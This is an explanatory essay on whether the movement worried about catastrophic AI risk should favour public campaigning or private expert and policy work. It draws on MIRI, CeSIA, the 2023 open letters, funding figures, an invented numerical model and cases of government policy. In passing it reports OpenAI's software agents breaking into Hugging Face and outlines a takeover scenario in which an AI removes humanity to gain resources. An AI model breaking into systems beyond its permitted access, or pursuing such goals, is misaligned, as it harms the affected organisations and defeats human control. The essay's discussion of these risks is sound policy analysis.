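# Public outreach and expert work on catastrophic AI risk: the trade-offs

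## Background: catastrophic AI risk and the people who warn about it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control or human extinction. A small community of researchers and writers has worried about it since the early 2000s, and its members disagree about whom they need to persuade. Some work with scientists, companies and officials, mostly out of public view. Others try to persuade the public through the press, advertising and protest. For about twenty years, the first approach was almost the only one. Public outreach has grown quickly since 2023, and some prominent people in the community think that is a mistake.

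### Catastrophe and present harms

Sam Altman described a typical version of the catastrophe in his 2015 blog posts, *Machine Intelligence*, some months before he co-founded the AI company OpenAI. In this scenario, a machine far more capable than any person pursues some goal. Because the resources that people live on are useful for that goal, the machine wipes out humanity without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

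Present harms are the damage that AI does or threatens in daily life now, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud and harm to children. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, gives the example of nonconsensual deepfakes that humiliate women. Present harms and catastrophic risks can overlap. Job loss is a present harm, but if AI systems took over most work and most decisions, people might lose control of their societies without any dramatic event, which writers on AI risk call gradual disempowerment. The two categories differ more sharply in their evidence. Deepfake victims can describe what happened to them, while the case for catastrophic risk has to rest on argument and on extrapolation from existing systems, because there is no past case of human extinction.

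Researchers who expect a catastrophe usually argue that companies are trying to build systems smarter than people and may succeed within years, but nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue what its makers intend, a problem called "alignment". They also argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to push people aside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has worked on alignment since about 2003. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that current technical understanding falls vastly short of what the task probably requires, and that rushing ahead will very likely cause human extinction.

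Sceptics dispute different steps in that argument. Some think that machines will not rival human intelligence soon, or ever. Others accept that they will but expect alignment to be manageable. For instance, language models may be better able than earlier designs to interpret human goals because they learn from human writing. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin raised this point with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, at a public event in March 2026.

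*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) also reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so at least half of them answered 5% or lower, and a minority with much higher answers pulled the mean up. Even 5% is a high figure for a profession to give for its own work, though it is far below MIRI's "very likely". The survey is three years old, and Kestin and Soares point out that people who have chosen a career in AI may lean towards low estimates. Specialists in AI safety are also divided. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which is based on interviews with 17 of them, found more opposition to the field's standard views than its interviewer expected.

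### Expert work and public outreach

Expert work is research, policy drafting and private persuasion aimed at specialists, companies and officials. Activists often call it the inside game. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the people who do it tend to work at the leading AI companies, in government or at think tanks. Public outreach, or the outside game, is media work, advertising, protest and organising aimed at people outside those circles.

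Outreach differs from expert work in its audience. A professor who gives a television interview is doing outreach, whatever her credentials, and a campaigner who briefs a minister in private is doing expert work. The Harvard event was outreach by this definition, even though a research institute's president spoke and a university co-hosted it. About 180 people came, many of them presumably through a bookshop's mailing list. Of the 89 who completed the organisers' questionnaires before and after the event, only ten rated themselves experts.

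An open letter that only scientists sign is harder to classify as outreach or expert work. If the signatories sent it privately to a minister, it would be expert work. Once they publish it with a press release, they are addressing the public, and the scientists' names are there to make the public listen. Such letters also have some effect on experts. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement on extinction, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its stated purposes are to open up discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. The second purpose matters to a researcher who had assumed that her colleagues would laugh at her for worrying about these risks. So the published letter is outreach with a useful side effect inside the profession, while the weeks or months of collecting signatures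 are expert work.

A campaign that asks citizens to write to their legislators is outreach, even though its final aim is to influence an official. The campaigners have to persuade the citizens first, and the legislator mainly receives evidence of how voters feel. If the same organisation sends its policy staff to the legislator's office with draft amendments, that visit is expert work. The labels describe activities rather than organisations, and one organisation can do both in a week.

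Some writing is open to anyone but has few readers. For years MIRI published much of its thinking on LessWrong, an open internet forum with a technical readership. Malo describes MIRI's past efforts as outreach to technical audiences, meaning people who might do relevant research, which is expert work as defined here. The boundary is not sharp, though. One reader who commented on his update claimed that posts on such forums reach decision-makers "surprisingly often".

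### The quiet years

MIRI began in 2000 with the opposite of its present aim. Its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Over the following years it did mathematical and engineering research and helped build a community of people interested in the risks of AI. Hardly any of this work was meant for the general public.

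The silence was partly deliberate. According to Transformer, people in the field believed that a small group of very able researchers could solve the problem, and that loud warnings might start a race, because some governments and investors would want to own a technology they were told could dominate the world. But insiders looking back in 2023 also gave more mundane reasons. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one participant recalled that the community was tiny and made up largely of computer scientists who weren't especially good at talking to people. It also had no agreed list of policies to ask for, and voters cared far more about the economy and health care. Another, who had organised volunteers to build public information websites, said that the community's thinkers had little faith in the public and sometimes actively discouraged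 broad outreach. These recollections come from people with reputations to defend, but they make it unlikely that strategy alone explains the silence.

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it a "dense meditation" that had nonetheless become a *New York Times* best-seller. According to the article, the book argues that true AI might prove more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. In blog posts in 2015, Sam Altman recommended the book as the best thing he had seen on the topic, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and urged governments to regulate its development.

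Altman then set about building it, and on 25 May 2015 he wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The email, which became public through a lawsuit, is in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman sent him a plan in which safety was to be "a first-class requirement", and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI.

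Bostrom's book was probably one of several reasons for OpenAI's founding, but how much it mattered is hard to say. Transformer reports that it was part of the motivation, and Altman's posts fit that account. But the email mentions Google and not Bostrom, and Musk has since given another reason, that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. A warning can start a race without reaching the general public. Altman and Musk were the kind of well-connected people whom a practitioner of the inside game would have been glad to brief, and Altman thanked Dario Amodei, now the head of the rival AI company Anthropic, for reading his drafts.

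By the end of 2022, the habit of caution was weakening. Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Grace (2022) felt she had to argue in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that trying to prevent dangerous machines from being built was an option "worthy of at least consideration".

### The two statements of 2023

The first big public appeal came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key companies, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The request was narrower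 than many people took it to be. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explained that the pause would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market.

The letter mixed present harms with catastrophic ones. One paragraph covered whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The letter's first footnote cited both a well-known critique of the harms of language models and Bostrom's book.

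Within a week, Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Anyone could add a name through a web form, and the count eventually passed 31,000. The letter succeeded in drawing publicity, but the six months passed without the public, verifiable pause that the signatories had wanted. Musk later founded his own AI company.

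On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement of one 22-word sentence, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Other signatories included Bill Gates, a member of the US Congress, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several professors at Chinese universities. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that the leaders of Meta had not signed.

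The sentence contained no specific measure for a government or company to adopt, which surely helps to explain who signed it. An executive who signed it gave up nothing, whereas following the pause letter would have meant halting the company's next training run. But readers who agreed with the sentence still did not know what to support.

The statement immediately drew suspicion. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. This is a natural suspicion, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, but it does not fit the many signatories who were academics with no AI product to sell. Altman had also published the same fear in 2015, before OpenAI existed, which is decent evidence that he believed it, though it does not prove that he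 had only one motive for repeating it in 2023. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, was addressing a different complaint when he said in the press release that governments and industry should confront the danger to human existence even as they deal with immediate risks such as misinformation.

Elsewhere the reception was warmer than the community had expected. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the CAIS sentence, although agreeing in a survey takes little effort and shows little about voters' priorities. Politicians were also paying attention. Malo attended one of the US Senate's private forums on AI that year, which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

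### Campaigners and their organisations

Full-scale campaigning began in 2025 and 2026. MIRI now aims to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, and takes its case to the public. Smaller groups have staged protests and hunger strikes. The Future of Life Institute gathered more than 134,000 signatures for a ban on superintelligence and helped coordinate a Pro-Human AI Declaration with unions and faith groups. According to Dawn, it also launched an $8 million advertising campaign in March 2026 aimed at voters in five US states.

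The organisations that appear most often in these disputes fall roughly into the following kinds.

| Kind of organisation | Examples | What it does | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research group | Redwood Research; MIRI before 2023 | Studies how to keep advanced AI safe | Researchers, AI companies |
| Safety team inside an AI company | Teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Does safety research and argues for computing power to do it with | Colleagues and executives |
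| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Tests companies' models | Officials, AI companies |
| Non-profit that combines both approaches | CAIS; Future of Life Institute; MIRI since 2023 | Publishes research or policy proposals, and runs open letters or media campaigns | Officials and the public |
| Protest group | PauseAI; Stop AI | Organises demonstrations against the race to build more powerful AI | The public, AI companies |
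| Media and training project | AI Risk Network; Frame Fellowship | Makes programmes about AI risk, or trains online video makers to do so | Viewers with no technical background |

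## What outreach and expert work compete for

Disputes over outreach and expert work often assume that more of one means less of the other. This is true of grant money, which a donor can spend only once, but less clearly true of a legislator's attention, because a campaign among her voters may make her more willing to meet an expert. The two approaches can compete for money and staff, they can damage each other, and an early step in one can rule out later steps in the other. These conflicts have different remedies, so an argument about one doesn't settle the others.

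### Shared resources, damage and order

The simplest conflict is over money and time. A foundation with $1 million to give can pay policy researchers or buy advertisements, and a good writer can spend the year drafting legislation or making videos. More money eases this conflict, which only affects people who could do either job. Wilson argues in *Effective AI Outreach* that outreach may be the best use of effort for people who can't do meaningful technical safety work within about three to five years. Volunteers also contribute hours that no research institute could have used. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a November 2026 guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, adds that insiders couldn't do some outreach themselves, because there are far too few of them to show politicians and journalists what ordinary people think.

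Extra money doesn't repair damage to the cause, and may make it worse. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects a wave of political donations from AI company employees who are about to become rich as their firms go public. He warns that spending money too narrowly and visibly galvanises opponents and could ruin the whole issue. He notes that high-profile spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid commenting on AI at all.

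Experts worry mostly about their access to officials. Charbel, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, wants the field to do more advocacy, but he concedes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that officials invite CeSIA into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and that groups known purely for advocacy hit a "glass ceiling" in international institutions. Experts may also lose credibility because of people they have never met. For example, police arrested a man for firebombing Sam Altman's house in April 2026, and Transformer reported that he had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server.

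The damage can run the other way, because experts who protect their access may weaken the public message. Charbel describes a joint submission to an international consultation from around ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI. The final text named no specific risk at all. Its drafters feared that officials who disagreed with a named risk would dismiss the letter before finishing it. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and then sent its own submission, which did name the risks. But CeSIA had also taken the page about risks off its own website to look more institutional, which Charbel now regrets. One reader told him that a policy adviser who visited the site would conclude that extinction wasn't a real concern, since CeSIA would obviously have mentioned it. (Charbel replied that 99% of CeSIA's impact comes from its other work.)

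Order matters because public advocacy is much harder to reverse than to start. An institute that has published neutral reports for five years can still call for a ban on superintelligence, but it will struggle to look neutral again afterward. It may also lose supporters if it changes its policy ask, the specific measure it wants a government or company to adopt. When the choice is otherwise close, this is a reason to begin quietly and keep the option of going public.

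Waiting also has irreversible downsides, though. If an organisation stays quiet until the evidence is overwhelming, other people may have already decided what the evidence means. Charbel argues that a crisis leads to regulation only if officials already understand the danger and trust somebody who can explain it. When the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments earlier in 2026, CeSIA tried to use the opportunity but, he admits, was too slow.

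### How each can help the other

PauseAI gives an example in a fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. At a conference the group held at the European Parliament, a member of the Parliament told the organisers that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. If what she said was true, another expert briefing would have achieved nothing, because she already agreed. But she might have been declining politely, and the anecdote comes from a group that was asking for money to build the public support she said she lacked.

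Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (October 2026), relayed an account from Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Soares had arranged to see one member of Congress in Washington, and about six came through the room with urgent questions. Mowshowitz also reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky for general readers, had directly persuaded Representative Greg Casar, so in his case outreach served the purpose of a private briefing.

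Campaigners can't claim all the credit for those meetings, which came after OpenAI's software agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and after the widely read resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. The lawmakers might have come even without the campaigning. But Soares was someone they could find when they wanted to talk, and they knew of him at least partly because he had gone public.

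Research helps advocates in turn. Charbel uses a paper on "agentic misalignment" in all his presentations to policymakers. He considers it the best demonstration that leading models could be dangerously misaligned. He used to think the field already had enough such demonstrations, but he changed his mind.

### A worked example

How to divide effort depends heavily on whether outreach and expert work need each other. A small example makes this easier to see. **All the numbers in it are invented.**

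In a simple model, a movement splits ten units of effort between outreach (x) and expert work (y), so x + y = 10. The chance that the public demands action is x/(x + 3), and the chance that experts have a sound proposal ready is y/(y + 3). The 3 in each formula sets how quickly returns diminish. Three units give a 0.5 chance, while all ten give only 0.77.

Suppose that a law passes only if there is both public demand and a sound proposal, and that the two chances are independent. The chance of success is their product:

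x/(x + 3) × y/(y + 3)

With 1 unit of outreach and 9 of expert work, the chance is 1/4 × 9/12, or 0.19. With 5 units of each, it is 5/8 × 5/8, or 0.39, about twice as high. If the movement puts everything into one approach, the chance is zero.

Suppose each unit of outreach also reduces the experts' credibility by 5% of its original level, so that the product is multiplied by a further (1 − 0.05x). At 5 and 5, the experts keep 75% of their credibility and the chance of success falls to 0.29. The best whole-number split is now 4 and 6, at 0.30, just ahead of 3 and 7. The damage lowers the chance of success a good deal but moves the best split by only one unit. Even if each unit of outreach removed 20% of the experts' original credibility, the best split would still include 2 units of outreach, because a proposal that nobody demands fails.

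The answer is quite different if either route can succeed alone. Perhaps experts can persuade companies privately to adopt safety measures, or perhaps angry voters can force legislators to act without a polished draft. If the two routes are independent, the movement fails only when both fail, and its chance of success is:

1 − (1 − x/(x + 3)) × (1 − y/(y + 3))

Putting all ten units into expert work now gives 0.77, and an even split gives 0.86. An even split is still better, but neglecting outreach no longer ruins the result. If the 5% loss of credibility also applies, every possible split falls between 0.77 and 0.80, so the choice between them would matter little.

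| Outreach (x) | Expert work (y) | Both needed | Both needed, with 5% credibility loss per unit | Either enough, no credibility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

The two routes may also succeed or fail together if both depend on the same thing, such as a sympathetic government. In the extreme case, the weaker route adds nothing to the stronger one, so the movement should specialise. Putting ten units into one approach gives a 0.77 chance of success, while splitting them evenly gives 0.625.

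These formulas don't give the real numbers, but they show a disagreement that participants often miss. Two people who agree about how much outreach harms experts can reasonably disagree about whether outreach is optional, if one thinks companies will listen to experts and the other thinks no serious measure will pass without voters' support.

### How people and money are divided now

The most detailed staffing figures come from a count that the director of a small Washington advocacy group posted on a forum in 2025. It covers AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and other rules for developing AI, and leaves out technical research. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. Because the figures are rough, he claims only that the ratio is at least three to one.

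He read organisations' websites and their staff's LinkedIn profiles. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people with titles such as "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did. He left out government employees and most professors.

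This estimate has obvious problems. One person made the judgements quickly, and he did not publish the list, although he offered to show it to people he trusted. He was also arguing for more spending on advocacy at a time when most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund his own group. He excluded that group's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. If all ten had counted as advocates, the ratio would have been about 3.1 researchers per advocate. He also excluded several large British research groups whose work is relevant to American policy, and including them would have raised the ratio. Job titles also don't show which researchers brief officials themselves. He tried to correct for this by assuming that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, which still left nearly three researchers for each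 advocate.

A bigger difficulty is that the division between researchers and advocates doesn't match the one between expert work and outreach. A government relations associate who lobbies legislators is doing expert work but counts as an advocate. The 55.75 advocates therefore include lobbyists as well as public campaigners, so the number working full time to persuade the American public must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

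The count is also out of date. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026, political action committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money. Leading the Future, an industry-backed committee that began with more than $100 million, had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Election advertising is a form of outreach, and a committee can buy a lot of it with very few staff, so a headcount now understates how much outreach reaches the public.

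This money does not seem to have reached the people who organise volunteers. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup published on 25 November 2026, calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the AI safety field. Gates says this of both American charities, which can do only limited lobbying, and American social welfare organisations, which can lobby much more freely. In Gates's view, a lack of funds can give a group a "scarcity mindset" that stops it from acting ambitiously, and more money would be useful within weeks rather than months. The roundup is good evidence of what these groups want but weaker evidence of what they could achieve, because most of the groups wrote their own entries, nobody independently verified them, and Gates founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control.

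The few published figures show small budgets for outreach. PauseAI says in its appeal that it has received $600,000 in total since 2023 and has used it to build an organised presence in more than 15 countries. One reader replied to ask how the group was telling its volunteers that it had money only until October. By comparison, Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is 60 times PauseAI's reported total. The two organisations do very different work and the sums may cover different periods, so the ratio doesn't show which would make better use of another million dollars.

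Leaders of AI safety organisations already say they want a change. Charbel cites a survey from the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security in which they put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities. Those categories include private lobbying as well as public campaigning, so the result supports a move away from technical research more clearly than a move towards public outreach.

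### Is political will the bottleneck?

Charbel thinks the main bottleneck in AI safety is that too few powerful people want to act. A bottleneck is the input where one more unit would help most. In the worked example, which has 1 unit of outreach and 8 of expert work, a second unit of outreach would raise the chance of success by 0.11, while a ninth unit of expert work would raise it by less than 0.01. In Charbel's view, political will is similarly scarce and research is plentiful.

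His main evidence is that companies and governments don't use the safety measures they already have. Experts long ago proposed making DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, but no government he knows of requires it. The non-profit SaferAI gave Anthropic, the highest-rated AI company, 35% for its management of risk. A company that combined the best practices of all its rivals would have scored 59%. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who thinks that a list of about 40 measures, none of which seem very hard, would remove much of the danger. But Shlegeris has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to adopt.

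Charbel estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This is a guess based on his own meetings. He also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. That search was misleading because people can describe the danger in other words, as a reader pointed out. The reader used an AI model to check each submission and found that 108 of them, or 7%, raised concerns such as loss of control. Charbel looked again and found that only about nine discussed human extinction, disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

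There is about one advocate for every 3.6 researchers, and Charbel would like there to be equal numbers, or even three advocates for every researcher. But most of the advocacy he has in mind is expert work, done through repeated private meetings with ministers' advisers, officials and senior journalists. He treats public pressure as a mostly separate route. A reader called Juan disagreed, arguing that public concern is one of the main things that changes policymakers' minds, because elected officials need votes and their staff answer to them. Charbel answered that this influence is too loose and slow for the time available, and that a direct conversation can reach the relevant people much sooner. So a person can accept that political will is the bottleneck and still spend nothing on advertising or protest.

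Other critics doubt that the research is ready. Without worked-out proposals, advocates have nothing to ask for, and a newly frightened official may do something useless or harmful. Charbel discusses the AI researcher Richard Ngo's version of this argument, which is that raising awareness without concrete proposals intensifies the AI race, for example by leading people to found companies such as OpenAI. Charbel agrees that advocacy goes wrong mainly when it raises awareness without making a request. He replies that advocates now have requests to make, including several American state laws and enforcement of the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

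That reply works better for some measures than for others. Incident reporting and outside testing need little further invention, and Charbel rightly says that governments would learn from them whether stronger measures were necessary. The reply is less convincing for an international agreement to slow AI development, because countries would have to check that their rivals were complying, though Charbel says basic verification methods are good enough to begin with. One of his readers doubted that current safety tests would still work on future systems that keep learning after their release. If the tests don't work on those systems, advocates could win a law that requires the wrong ones.

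Charbel complains that industry lobbyists all want less regulation, while AI safety advocates bring different demands to summits. He proposes that the advocates agree on one demand, and he suspects that agreeing matters more than which one they choose. I doubt that officials would care so little which demand it was, since they would have to defend the details.

He wrote the essay in the summer of 2026, before lawmakers rushed to Soares's meeting, where they asked him, among other things, "What do we do?" If more politicians now want to act, political will is less scarce than it was, and additional work on a sound proposal is worth more.

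## The argument for working through experts and officials

The case for concentrating on expert work combines four claims:

1. A few people make the important decisions about AI, and specialists can reach them directly.
2. Useful policy asks are technical and keep changing, while a mass movement holds on to simple ones.
3. Nobody can see catastrophic risk fall, so a movement cannot tell whether it is winning.
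4. Experts have little credibility to spare and can easily lose it.

If all four claims are true, a mass movement would press crude or outdated demands on officials whom experts could have persuaded anyway, and would reduce those experts' influence. The first claim comes mainly from people who brief officials for a living. The policy writer Anton Leicht made the other three in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book for general readers.

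### Reaching the people who decide

Charbel-Raphael of CeSIA makes the first claim in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), where he writes that only two or three people in the French executive really matter for his purposes. The president's office sets the long-term direction, while the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide matters such as what the national AI safety institute does. Parliament matters less, partly because France's main AI law comes from the European Union. He would therefore much rather brief one cabinet adviser well than one ordinary member of parliament. Most of the senior European policymakers he works with don't take Twitter seriously as a source, so he relies on emails and conversations.

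He doesn't think this holds everywhere. In Britain the prime minister comes from Parliament, and backbenchers can force the government to act, so it made sense for the campaign group ControlAI to brief more than 140 lawmakers. International bodies such as the G7 have no parliament to lobby, and ministers and officials decide nearly everything.

However, AI companies can reach the same few people, often more easily. In spring 2026, officials from several US agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. On 21 May, when executives were already travelling to the signing ceremony, the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his job as the White House's AI adviser two months earlier, phoned President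 Trump to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build advanced models, made similar calls. Trump postponed the signing indefinitely, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Twelve days later, he issued an order that asked companies for up to 30 days instead of 90, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

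So a handful of people did decide, but a few phone calls apparently counted for more than weeks of work by specialists. Europe has a similar imbalance. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

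Industry access to government can support caution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in 2023 about whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). He was also the guest at the November 2024 cabinet meeting where Keir Starmer's government agreed its commitment to AI. But a minister who hears about the danger from the head of an AI company will probably also hear that company's views on what to do about it.

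### What insiders won and how much of it lasted

The usual evidence that expert work succeeds is President Biden's executive order on AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Act, all from 2023 and 2024. By late 2026, Trump had rescinded the order, British ministers had kept and enlarged the institute, and the EU had delayed part of its law.

Biden's order of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. The RAND Corporation, a large American research organisation, helped write it. The most detailed public account of RAND's role is in a hostile letter from the Republican senator Ted Cruz, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety. He also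 writes that all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress appeared in the order. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz wanted to make RAND look powerful, but RAND clearly made some contribution, because its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged the help before Biden signed the order.

Federal agencies then carried out more than one hundred actions under the order in its first year, according to the White House (2024). Trump repealed it in January 2025, within hours of returning to office (Fortune, 2025), so it lasted less than fifteen months. A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and recommended that Congress consider more permanent legislation.

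A small testing centre in the Commerce Department, also created in the Biden years, still exists under a new name but is weak. It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear will let politics affect the findings. American policy on testing is now mostly voluntary. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Later that month six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility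 Accord* (2026) calls this a light regulatory approach.

The British institute has done much better. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the technology investor Ian Hogarth led in 2023, according to British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. It recruited technical staff from leading AI companies to test models, and Transformer credits it with inspiring similar institutes in other countries. The institute has outlasted both Sunak and Starmer. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced a further £120 million for it in October 2026. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) notes that the trade body had also asked for more funding for the institute in its budget submission.

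Insiders can't take all the credit for the institute, though. Sunak became interested in the spring of 2023, when the pause letter was in the news and Hogarth himself had written a widely read newspaper article about the race to "God-like AI". An institute that tests models is also much weaker than a law that can stop a company from releasing one. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

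The AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes requirements for transparency and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Transformer reports that safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed these requirements. Charbel-Raphael also credits unnamed insiders with the provisions on general-purpose models. He says that the original plan was to draft the code of practice for those models with industry alone, and that civil society helped to draft it only because somebody changed that plan.

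The EU has since postponed some of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses credit, to December 2027 and August 2028. The provisions on general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, remain in the law, but Charbel-Raphael worries that even plain violations of the Act could bring no meaningful penalties, as he says has largely happened with the EU's rules for social media. The Act also doesn't cover military uses or models that a company uses only internally.

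These cases suggest that a policy's legal form strongly affects whether it survives. One president could cancel an executive order with a signature. Closing the British institute would have meant dismissing its specialists and giving up an organisation that industry also valued. The EU could delay its Act only by passing another law. But laws usually need a parliament, and Charbel-Raphael himself says that the general-purpose provisions would not exist without the European Parliament. Experts who want lasting results therefore can't deal only with two or three people in the executive, and the more legislators they need, the more public opinion is likely to matter.

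### CeSIA's invisible work

Charbel-Raphael thinks the AI safety community undervalues private policy work because it rarely sees any. He estimates that 70% of what CeSIA does is invisible, mostly private memos and letters that each go to a single policymaker. He guesses the figure is about 90% for policy work inside governments.

He says newcomers tend to arrive at a first meeting with urgent talking points and deliver them regardless of what the official needs that day. He calls this the "bazooka" and used to do it himself. It can work with legislators, because there are hundreds of them, but it is risky in an executive where three or four connected people matter, since one bad meeting can spoil the relationship with all of them. He now prefers to find out what an official is working on that month and help with it, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophe. He might send a short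 note, make an introduction or point out that another government has already used a certain phrase, so the official can repeat it safely. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to his real concern, and by then they trust each other enough for a frank answer.

Some of this work ends up in official documents. A UNESCO working group was drafting a report on "red lines" for AI, meaning limits that nobody should cross. The draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave, so it largely left out loss of control. CeSIA wrote a section on AI behaviour, and the group included it. CeSIA also helped add questions about whistleblower protection and thresholds for severe risk to a G7 questionnaire for AI companies, whose answers will be public.

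Outsiders usually can't check how much credit CeSIA deserves for such changes, because the memos are private and officials seldom say who gave them an idea. If ten organisations recommend incident reporting and a ministry adopts it, all ten can truthfully report that their recommendation became policy, even if the ministry had already decided to adopt it. Charbel-Raphael's list of invisible successes includes persuading Sunak to take AI risk seriously and shaping the UK institute, but he doesn't know who was responsible for many of the items. After readers complained that the list seemed to claim credit, he added that CeSIA "was not in the vast majority of those rooms".

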